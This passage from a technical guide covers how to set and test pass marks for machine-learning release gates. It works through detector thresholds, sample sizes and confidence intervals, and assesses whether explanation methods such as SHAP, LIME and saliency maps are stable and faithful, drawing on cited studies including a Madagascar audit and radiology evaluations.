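PEDM could therefore pass a gate based only on AUROC with a threshold that almost never triggers an alarm, and a detector that flags steps at random could pass a gate based only on delay. A better test for such a controller would first fix the alarm threshold, then check the false alarm rate on normal flights, and then count how often the alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work. For example, if switching to a safe mode takes 50 steps, an alarm with 40 steps left comes too late.

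The result would still depend on the size of the fault, so the pass mark would have to specify the faults and their severity. For the spacecraft that moved too far, PEDM's AUROC was 0.93 at the severity used in the main test but 0.61 at the mildest setting. The figures come from one controller in one simple simulation, so the ranking of the detectors may well differ on a real aircraft.

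## How is a pass mark chosen, and how much testing does it take?

The simplest way to set a pass mark is to pick a round number a little below what the system already achieves. In early runs, the marketing assistant that Maiorano describes completed 92% to 95% of its tasks and cited sources in 88% to 95% of the cases that called for them. Maiorano set both pass marks at 80%. Marks set this way catch a large drop in performance but can miss a smaller one. If task success fell from 93% to 81%, the failure rate would nearly triple and the build would still pass. The 15-second limit on response time has a firmer basis, because internal testers gave up when answers took longer.

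A team can also set the pass mark by comparing the new model with the one it replaces, weighing the consequences of each kind of error, or working back from a safety target for the whole system. Whichever method it uses, the team needs enough test data to tell a pass from a fail.

### Amazon's alert at 0.90

SageMaker, a machine-learning service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), raises an alert when a model's features rank very differently in live data than they did in the training data. It watches models already in use, but a team could apply the same rule to test data before release. The service compares the rankings with a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* defines as follows:

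NDCG = DCG / iDCG, where DCG = Σ a(f′<sub>i</sub>) / log₂(i + 1)

Here f′<sub>i</sub> is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and a(f′<sub>i</sub>) is that feature's attribution in the training data. iDCG is the same sum with the features in their training order, so an unchanged ranking scores 1. Dividing by the logarithm gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.50.

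AWS's example is a college admissions model with attributions of 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. If the order reverses completely, DCG is 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.72. iDCG is 1.04, so the score is 0.69. The same formula gives a score for every possible order:

| Order in live data | NDCG | Alert below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, grades, class rank | 1.00 | no |
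| SAT, class rank, grades | 0.94 | no |
| Grades, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | no |
| Grades, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | yes |
| Class rank, SAT, grades | 0.71 | yes |
| Class rank, grades, SAT | 0.69 | yes |

Grades can replace the SAT score as the main factor without triggering an alert. In general, swapping the top two features triggers an alert only if the top feature's attribution in the training data was at least 1.6 times that of the second.

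A limit of 0.90 is also less strict than it sounds, because bad rankings still score fairly high. A random shuffle of the features would score 0.85 on average, which is the mean of the six orders.

The live attributions affect the score only through their order. In AWS's example they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which gives a score of 0.69, but nearly tied values of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35 would give the same score. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the service uses global SHAP values, which summarize many predictions, and the alert does not name a feature. The reasons for individual refusals could therefore change considerably while the overall ranking stayed the same. A lender that cares about the main reason on each notice would do better to limit the flip rate of that reason.

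### One study, two limits

The competence-envelope study by Shakhovska and colleagues shows how a small difference in a pass mark can change a verdict. Their conformal method targets 90% coverage, but they accept a model if its measured coverage is at least 88%. Some slack makes sense, because a system with a true coverage of exactly 90% would measure below that about half the time.

The paper says that its two minimums for coverage, 0.88 and 0.90, are "never interchanged", but its results do interchange them. For the model with 2,400 training messages, coverage in February was 0.89 and explanation drift was 0.18, within the limit of 0.20. In the map of the envelope, the minimum is 0.88, so the model counts as trustworthy in February. In the discussion of early warnings, the minimum is 0.90, so the model no longer counts as trustworthy from February onwards.

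Raising the limit from 0.88 to 0.90 would also shrink the envelope from four combinations of month and training size to two, both from January. The higher limit would stop the model in February instead of March. Confident errors, where the model was sure of a wrong answer, rose from 2% of messages in January to 4% in February, 5% in March and 9% in May. Either limit would be defensible if the team had chosen it before seeing the results.

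### Comparing a new model with the old one

A team replacing a model can require the new one to be better than the old one, or at least not much worse. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. The team writes a condition using the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of inputs on which their predictions differ. One popular condition requires the new model to be more accurate while changing few predictions, so that users don't notice a sudden change.

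The system then calculates how many test examples the team has to provide. These figures are for 32 successive versions, with a 99.99% chance that every estimate is within the error tolerance:

| Condition | Error tolerance | Examples if developers don't see the results | Examples if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above a fixed mark | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| Accuracy above a fixed mark | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
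| More accurate than the old model | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| More accurate than the old model | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

A tolerance five times smaller requires 25 times as many examples. Comparing the new model with the old one takes about four times as many examples as testing it against a fixed mark, because two estimates can be wrong, so each can be off by only half the tolerance. The test also needs more examples if developers see the results, because they learn something about the test set from each pass or fail and may end up fitting the next version to it.

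However, much of the labelling is unnecessary, because when the two models give the same prediction, the right answer can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Renggli and colleagues calculate that if the models disagree on no more than 10% of inputs, the team needs to label only 2,188 examples for each new version, even with a tolerance of one point.

Comparing explanation stability requires no labels, because a flip rate only compares a model's explanations with one another. The hypothetical lender could run the old and new models on the same applications and allow the new model's flip rate to be at most one percentage point higher. But if ten releases in a row each raised the rate by one point, it would climb from 5% to 15% even though every release passed the test. A fixed upper limit on the flip rate would prevent this.

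### Putting a price on each error

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) judges a detector, or monitor, by its consequences. The hazard that a monitor removes is called its safety gain, and the hazard that remains is called the residual hazard. The two add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. The paper also counts an availability cost, since a monitor that keeps interrupting the system makes it less useful.

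For the lender, all three can be in dollars. Suppose it receives 2,000 applications a day, two of them unfamiliar, and each false alarm costs $15 of a loan officer's time. It can choose between two alarm thresholds:

| | No detector | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar files caught | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| Familiar files flagged | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar files missed per day | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
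| False alarms per day | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Daily cost if a miss costs $2,000 | $4,000 | $1,500 | $1,900 |
| Daily cost if a miss costs $10,000 | $20,000 | $6,300 | $3,500 |

The strict threshold is cheaper only if a missed file costs more than about $3,000. A pass mark of 90% detection would rule out the lenient threshold even when it is cheaper. The lender could instead set its pass mark as a maximum daily cost and let the developers find the best threshold.

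This method depends on estimates that may be poor. Few lenders know what share of their applications is unfamiliar, and the loss from one bad loan varies a lot. The method is even harder to apply to explanations. If a notice gives the wrong main reason, the applicant may spend a year paying down debt that wasn't the problem, and that harm will never appear in the lender's accounts.

### Working back from a safety target

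In aviation and driving, choosing a pass mark usually starts with how often the whole system may fail dangerously. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for each machine-learning component at the specification stage, and to define requirements for OOD detection at the same stage. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) derives component requirements using fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the component failures that could cause it.

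A runtime detector loosens the requirement on the model, because only the failures that the detector misses do harm. For this reason, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) includes the detection rate in its estimate of the system's failure probability.

In an example with invented numbers, the camera system that helps pilots find the runway is allowed at most 1 dangerous error from unfamiliar conditions per 100,000 approaches. Such conditions occur on 1 approach in 1,000, and the system makes a dangerous error on half of those. Without a detector, that is 1 approach in 2,000, or 50 times the limit, so the detector and the pilot together can let through at most 2% of these errors. If pilots fail to take over in time after 1% of alarms, the detector can miss about 1% of the errors. If they failed after 3% of alarms, even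 a perfect detector would not meet the limit, and the team would have to improve the fallback.

For systems in continuous operation, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) starts from a limit on dangerous failures per hour and accounts for how often the system calls the component. With a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours and ten calls per hour, the component may give one dangerous output in ten million calls. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure.

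Sometimes the target doesn't translate into a single number. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) simulates encounters between aircraft to determine how well a camera system must detect other planes. It varies the field of view and the probability of detection to find the combinations that keep the aircraft safe.

*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) requires, with no tolerance for error, that every input the detector accepts lie inside the specified operating domain and that the network be certain about it. Tests can reveal violations of these requirements, but they cannot prove that a detector will never violate them, however many trials succeed.

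### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the lender limits the flip rate to 10% and tests 200 refused applications, each with one perturbed copy. The top reason changes in 16 of them, which is 8%. To see how far the true rate might be from this, the lender can calculate a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.08, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 5.0% to 12.6%. The estimate meets the limit, but the upper bound does not. If the gate uses the estimate, a model with a true flip rate of 12% will pass more than one time in five. If it uses the upper bound, a model can pass with at most 11 flips in 200 applications. If the observed flip rate stayed at 8%, the lender would have to test about 865 applications for the model to pass.

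Making more copies of the same applications doesn't solve the problem, because copies of one application tend to flip together. With 20 copies each, the lender would have 4,000 comparisons, and treating these as independent would give an 8% flip rate a misleadingly narrow interval of 7.2% to 8.9%. In the extreme case, where an applicant's top reason changes on every copy or on none, the 4,000 comparisons contain no more information than the original 200.

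The simplest test for a detector allows no misses. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching 59 unfamiliar inputs in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 independent trials without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. The runway detector would have to show a miss rate below 1%, which takes 299 such trials.

Small tests of this kind reject many good detectors. A detector that misses only 1% of unfamiliar inputs is five times better than a 5% limit requires, but it has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 trials. A larger test can allow a few misses and give the same assurance:

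| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The trials have to be independent here too, so 59 frames from one video of a foggy runway count as closer to one trial than to 59.

The team also needs separate data for choosing the alarm threshold and for testing it, since a threshold will look better on the data used to choose it. *READY or Not* (2026) does this for AI agents that handle some cases alone and send the rest to a reviewer. It chooses the cutoff on one set of cases, aiming 5 percentage points above the required success rate, then applies it unchanged to 375 other cases. The paper calculates a lower confidence bound on the success rate for the cases the agent handles alone. The bound doesn't cover the cases that go to a reviewer, for which the paper assumes a result.

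### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

A detector can meet its pass mark even if almost all of its alarms are false. Suppose 1 application in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 applications, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct, so loan officers would read about 55 familiar applications for every unfamiliar one. If 5% of applications were unfamiliar, 49% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

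The usual alarm threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so most alarms are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1 in 1,000 applications is unfamiliar, the detector could flag no more than 0.09% of familiar ones for half of its alarms to be correct. The lender can check this limit using only familiar applications. It would need to test about 3,300 of them without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the detector meets the limit. A detector with so few false alarms will probably also catch fewer unfamiliar applications, so the lender would have to test the detection rate again at the new threshold.

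### Several gates together

If a stability gate and an OOD gate each wrongly block 5% of good models and err independently, the two together block about 10%. Six such gates would block 26%.

The trade-off is different when many tests measure the same requirement. Pollanen calculates how many tests a team needs for 99% of cleared models to be good, if a model must pass every test. As in the earlier example from the same paper, there are 100 flawed models for every good one, and each test wrongly passes 30% of the flawed models and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones.

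If the tests err independently, eight are enough. Out of 1,000 flawed models, 1,000 × 0.3⁸ = 0.07 pass on average. Out of ten good ones, 10 × 0.95⁸ = 6.6 pass, so 99% of the cleared models are good. But a flaw that one test misses often escapes similar tests too. Pollanen models this by giving each model a hidden score on every test and letting the scores correlate:

| Correlation of hidden scores | Tests needed | Good models that pass |
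|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Pollanen proves that requiring more passes always makes clearance more reliable in this model, as long as the correlation is the same for good and flawed models. A team that looks only at reliability will therefore always require every test to pass, but as the number of tests grows, that rule eventually rejects almost all the good models. Pollanen recommends choosing the most lenient rule that still meets the reliability target. If no rule meets it, the team should say so rather than fall back on the strictest one.

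The correlation matters a great deal, and teams rarely have a good estimate of it. In one of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 candidate models, ten of them good, and requires each to pass 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, about 94% of the models that pass all 12 are good. If it is 0.4, only 62% are. Stability tests that use the same explanation method probably correlate strongly, because a weakness in the method would affect all of them.

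These figures come from a mathematical model, not from real release pipelines. Pollanen also gives a way to certify a gate from data without assuming any particular correlation, but it needs far more data than most teams could collect. For the same target and a shortlist of 20 possible gates, a team would have to test about 221,000 independent flawed models and have none pass. This figure also assumes the team has already shown that the gate passes at least 30% of the good models.

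### The inconclusive verdict

With so much uncertainty, a gate that can only pass or fail a model will often have to guess. AgentAssay, the testing system that Bhardwaj developed for AI agents, has a third verdict. It calculates the Wilson interval for the agent's success rate and compares it with the pass mark:

- If the whole interval is at or above the mark, the agent passes.
- If the whole interval is below the mark, the agent fails.
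- If the mark falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

By the same logic, the lender's 16 flips in 200 are inconclusive, because the 10% limit lies between 5.0% and 12.6%. When AgentAssay runs several test scenarios, any failure blocks the release. A person reviews the release if no scenario fails but at least one is inconclusive, or if the tests covered too little of the agent's tools and behavior.

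More runs can settle an inconclusive result, but they cost money. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run of a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. For routine releases, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario. But with an 85% pass mark and the interval rule, an agent passes in 30 runs only if all 30 succeed. A result of 22 to 29 successes is inconclusive, and 21 or fewer is a failure. An agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time would get a perfect score only about one time in five, so most of its releases would go to a reviewer.

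Adding runs until the interval clears the pass mark is invalid because it gives an agent just below the mark many chances to pass by luck. Pollanen warns that an ordinary confidence bound loses its guarantee under repeated checking. AgentAssay can instead use a sequential test, which remains valid when results are checked after every run. The test compares how likely the results so far would be if the agent met the mark with how likely they would be if it fell short by a set amount, and it stops once the evidence clearly favors one. By Bhardwaj's formulas, telling a 90% success rate from 80% takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test needs.

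Renggli and colleagues' system also returns "unknown" when the interval is too wide, but it has no reviewer, so the team must decide in advance whether "unknown" counts as a pass or a fail. The users they worked with generally counted it as a pass when the condition only set a minimum quality to catch obvious bugs. They counted it as a fail when the new model had to be better than the old one.

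## Can an explanation be stable and still be wrong?

Yes, and the simplest example is an explanation that never changes. If the hypothetical lender printed "debt" as the main reason on every refusal notice, its flip rate would be zero, whatever its model did. If debt was the main reason for only 400 of 1,000 refusals, the other 600 notices would be wrong, and a gate that tested only stability would still pass them.

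A less obvious failure is an explanation that changes with the input but does not depend on the model. For example, an edge detector simply traces the outlines in a picture. On a photograph of a bird, it marks the beak and wings, the features people expect a bird classifier to use, so its output could easily pass for a saliency map.

### Randomizing the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this failure by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and making a new saliency map after each step. This erases what the network learned, so a map that describes the network should change a great deal.

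Two of the methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps even when the weights in every layer were random. Guided Backprop calculates a gradient but discards negative values as it moves back through the network. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from a late layer and gives a coarser map, passed because their maps changed substantially.

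The result for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient between a blank image and the real one, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Randomization scrambled the signs of the maps' pixel values but left much of the pattern in their sizes, so the bird was still visible in a map of sizes alone.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it.

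Later work disputed the test on several grounds, the first being its treatment of signs. Yeh and colleagues randomized only the last layer of an image network and compared the maps before and after. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without them, so the method could pass or fail depending on whether the comparison kept the signs.

The choice of images also affects the test result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed the test on these images, so it gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

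Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more basic objection, which is that the test rewards noise. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for images with no shared structure. One of its factors is:

(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C)

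Here σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of the two maps, σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero. An explanation method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients resemble noise in many networks, which may partly explain why they pass.

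Binder and colleagues also point out that a partly randomized network keeps some of its trained layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should still give the lake a low value after the upper layers are randomized. This objection is weaker once every layer is random. But Guided Backprop also did well on a different test, where it clearly beat plain gradients. In that test, the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and watched how the prediction changed.

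The order of randomization can matter as much as the method. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 between the original map and the new one when layers were randomized from the top down through the fourth layer, but 0.92 when only the fourth layer was randomized. A gate based on this test would have to fix the order, the similarity measure and how signs are treated in advance.

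### The Madagascar food-security audit

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) measures stability and faithfulness together. The data are 253 records from the regions of Madagascar, with 83 features such as rainfall, rice production and market prices. The researchers trained models to predict one of four levels of chronic malnutrition and explained the predictions with SHAP and LIME. They then averaged a robustness score and a fidelity score into a "Trust Score", but both component scores have serious problems.

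The audit tested robustness by adding random noise to each of 30 test records ten times. Each list of attributions was rescaled to add up to 1, and the lists were compared using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists. The robustness score is 1 minus the average divergence. XGBoost, a boosted decision-tree model, scored 0.978 with SHAP, the highest result in the audit.

For some records, however, SHAP gave all 83 features an attribution of exactly zero. A list of zeros can't be rescaled to add up to 1, so the researchers first added a tiny number, 10⁻¹⁰, to every entry. With zeros both before and after the noise, the calculation goes as follows:

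1. Both lists start as (0, 0, …, 0).
2. After the addition, both are (10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁰, …, 10⁻¹⁰).
3. Dividing by the total, 83 × 10⁻¹⁰, turns both into (1/83, 1/83, …, 1/83).
4. The lists are identical, so the divergence is 0 and the robustness is 1.

The method thus converts an empty explanation into a perfectly stable one in which all 83 features matter equally. An explainer that returned only zeros would outperform every real explainer in the audit.

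The same fix can also make a trivial change look large. Suppose the noise changes one feature's SHAP attribution from zero to 0.000001. Rescaling turns that into 99% of the total, and the robustness for this comparison drops from 1 to about 0.08 (with base-2 logarithms).

Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the zeros to mean that "nothing matters, because the model already knows the answer". That is hard to reconcile with how SHAP works. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, so they can all be zero only if the two outputs are equal. A very confident prediction should differ from the average one, so a software error or an explanation of the wrong class seems more likely.

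The fidelity score has a different problem. It replaces the *k* most important features with their averages and measures how much the output *f* changes:

F<sub>k</sub> = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without top features)| / |f(x)|

(The paper adds a tiny number to the denominator here too.) If the explanation found the features that matter, removing them should change the output a lot. But a large change gives a low score:

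| Output before | Output after | Calculation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.60/0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 1 − 0.01/0.80 | 0.99 |

The paper wrongly states that a score near 1 indicates that the features matter, although later in the same paragraph it correctly states that the score approaches 1 when removing features barely changes the output.

For a neural network explained by LIME, removing the top three features gave a fidelity of 0.984, and the paper calls these features "genuinely important". But under the formula, that fidelity means removing them changed the output by only 1.6% on average. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%, yet LIME has the higher Trust Score for this network.

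Replacing each fidelity score F with 1 − F gives a very different ranking:

| Model and explainer | Robustness | Average fidelity | Trust Score | Trust Score with 1 − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The correction puts SHAP ahead of LIME for the neural network, but it also moves XGBoost with SHAP, the pair with the empty explanations, into first place. This is partly because the score is an average, so high robustness can make up for low fidelity. An explainer that returned only zeros would have a robustness of 1, so even with a corrected fidelity of 0 it would score 0.50, more than either explainer achieves on the neural network. Separate pass marks for robustness and fidelity would avoid this.

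XGBoost's fidelity was also 0.62 whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to overconfidence and say the output shifts by about the same fraction regardless of which features they remove. Their experiment can't show that, because they always removed the features the explainer ranked highest. Perhaps one or two features decide the prediction and both explainers found them. Removing three features at random would help distinguish the two possibilities.

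### Saliency maps in radiology

Radiologists met the same problem earlier. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight kinds of saliency map on two sets of chest X-rays. One set had outlines of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia. The journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2021. It has four criteria, each with a minimum standard:

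- Localization: the map must match the diseased area better than an average of all the marked areas in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.
- Weight randomization: after the researchers randomize the whole network, the new map must resemble the old one less than maps of two different patients resemble each other. They took the average SSIM of 50 random pairs as the threshold.
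- Repeatability: maps from two separately trained copies of the same network must have an SSIM above 0.5.
- Reproducibility: maps from two different network designs must also have an SSIM above 0.5.

None of the eight met all four. In this table, the first result in each cell is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia:

| Map | Localization | Weight randomization | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
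|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| GradCAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / pass |
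| Guided Backprop | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / fail |
| Guided GradCAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | pass / pass | fail / pass |
| XRAI | pass / pass | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass |

XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, had the best localization and the highest repeatability on both datasets. On pneumonia its repeatability was 0.84, above the 0.80 of a network trained specifically to find the disease. But its maps changed too little when the network's weights were randomized, so matching XRAI maps are weak evidence that two trained networks reason the same way. Part of the pattern probably comes from the regions in the X-ray itself.

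The saliency maps located disease poorly overall. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a map that covers the diseased area and nothing else. On pneumothorax, the maps scored between 0.02 and 0.22, compared with 0.40 for a network trained to outline the disease. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps from an untrained network located the disease better than those from the trained one.

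The localization criterion does not measure faithfulness, though. If a network uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, a faithful map will highlight the drain and fail the criterion. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this. The maps that exposed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks by highlighting letters in the corners would also have scored poorly.

The pass rule for randomization is also debatable. On pneumothorax, plain gradients failed and Guided Backprop passed, the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the threshold differs between methods. Gradient maps are noisy, so two patients' maps already differ a lot, and the map from a random network has to differ even more to pass.

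Later studies of medical images have also been discouraging. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) subtly altered chest X-rays to test sensitivity, meaning whether the saliency map changes when the prediction does. For seven methods, the correlation between the two changes was at most 0.25. They also lowered a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve by 8.6% without affecting its saliency map. Under a stability gate, the unchanged map would have counted in the prototype's favor.

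In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist checked 150 GradCAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a comparison in which seven saliency methods consistently did worse than radiologists at locating ten common findings on chest X-rays. Both results concern localization, so they don't show whether the maps were unfaithful to the models or the models relied on the wrong parts of the images.

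### When the model's reasons really change

A stability gate can also reject an explanation that should change. In the original loan example, SHAP's main reason changed when the debt share fell below 40%, and both notices were correct. Such changes can occur near a decision boundary or any threshold inside the model.

Suppose the lender lowers the debt share by one percentage point in 1,000 refused applications, and the top reason changes in 60. It stays the same in 94%, so the explanations just miss a pass mark of 95%. But if the debt share crossed the 40% line in 45 of those 60 applications, those changes were justified. The other 15, or 1.5% of all cases, are suspicious.

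Zhang and colleagues at Workday tried to exclude justified changes by counting only texts whose prediction stayed the same. That wouldn't work here, because the lender refuses all 45 applicants before and after the change. The lender would have to look at the score, which jumps by 25 points.

Researchers have proposed two ways to separate justified from unjustified changes. The first, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) attributes to Wiegreffe and colleagues, applies to models that write an explanation along with their answer. Testers add more and more noise to the input and check whether the answers and the explanations become unstable at the same noise levels. If the answers start changing but the explanations don't, the two are probably not connected.

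*Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes the other approach, in which testers shift the input in a way that leaves the model's behavior unchanged by design. Any change in the explanation is then a fault. For example, the lender could record every income as $1,000 lower than it is and have the model add the $1,000 back.

If an explanation varies more than the model justifies, that is evidence against it. Yeh and colleagues prove that an explanation that changes much more than the model's output around some input must be unfaithful somewhere nearby, by their measure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. That may hold as a rule of thumb for choosing among reasonable methods, but the constant explanation and the XRAI maps are clear exceptions.

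### Stability at the cost of faithfulness

A team with an unstable explanation can change either the model or the explanation. The lender could replace its sudden 25-point penalty with a gradual one that takes off 2.5 points for each percentage point of debt share between 35% and 45%. An applicant with a debt share of 40.5% would then lose 13.75 points for debt, and one with 39.5% would lose 11.25. If both also lose 20 points for two late payments, late payments are the main reason in both cases. The explanation is now stable and faithful, but the lender has a different model, which also penalizes applicants with a debt share of 36%.

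Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". Chen, Guo and colleagues use this approach in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, where they train models so that the most important features stay the same.

If the team can't change the model, it can smooth the explanation instead. SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of an input, calculates the gradient for each and averages the results. Tan and Tian prove that smoothing can make an explanation less faithful as it becomes more robust. The averaged gradient describes a smoothed version of the model rather than the one in use.

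Smoothing doesn't always buy stability, however. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, tried it on simple mathematical functions. They defined faithfulness as closeness to the true slope and robustness as how little the explanations differ between inputs. For three of their functions, in one dimension, the effect of smoothing can be worked out exactly. If the noise has a standard deviation of δ, the smoothed slopes are:

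| Function | True slope | Smoothed slope | True slopes at two inputs | Smoothed slopes with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | cos x | cos x × e<sup>−δ²/2</sup> | 1 and −1 (x = 0 and π) | 0.61 and −0.61 |
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | 3 and 12 (x = 1 and 2) | 6 and 15 |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ × e<sup>δ²/2</sup> | 1 and 2.72 (x = 0 and 1) | 1.65 and 4.48 |

For the sine function, the two explanations move closer together, from 2 apart to 1.21, and each is now wrong by 0.39. Tan and Tian describe this trade-off. With δ = 3, both slopes would be about 0.01 in size, so heavy smoothing leads back to the constant explanation. For x³, the explanations are 9 apart before and after, and smoothing only makes them less accurate. For eˣ, they move further apart and become less accurate. Tadesse and colleagues found the same pattern for the last two in their experiments.

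Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that modest smoothing can improve both properties. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the maximum sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 (lower is better for both). On a set of small color photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 and sensitivity didn't change.

The two papers measure faithfulness differently. Infidelity is the average squared error in using the explanation to predict how the output will respond to a substantial change in the input. A raw slope can predict this response poorly, and averaging the slopes around the input can improve the prediction. Tadesse and colleagues compare the explanation with the raw slope, so any departure from it counts as an error. A gate that allows smoothing therefore has to specify the input changes whose effects the explanation should predict.

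Tadesse and colleagues also show that the right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the user. They cite experiments in which people checking a model for compliance did better with faithful explanations, while people answering "what if" questions did better with robust ones. Since a release gate is a compliance check, this suggests setting the standard for faithfulness first, then asking for as much stability as that standard allows.

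### Pairing stability with other tests

Stability tests and weight randomization tests catch opposite failures. The constant explanation passes a stability test but fails when the weights are randomized, because it still doesn't change. Fresh random noise fails the stability test but passes the randomization test, because it changes every time. But an explanation method could pass both tests and still be useless. Suppose it used the model's weights only to choose a random list of features, then returned that list for every input. The list would be perfectly stable, and randomizing the weights would produce a new one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) accordingly treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

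A third test has to check whether the features in the explanation affect the output. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two common measures for explanations that select part of the input. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it receives only the selected part, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected part is removed, and a large drop is good.

These can favor different explanations. In an invented example, a model is 95% confident that the phrase "truly great, superb" is positive:

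| Selected word | Confidence with only this word | Confidence without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 85% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| truly | 50% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.10 |

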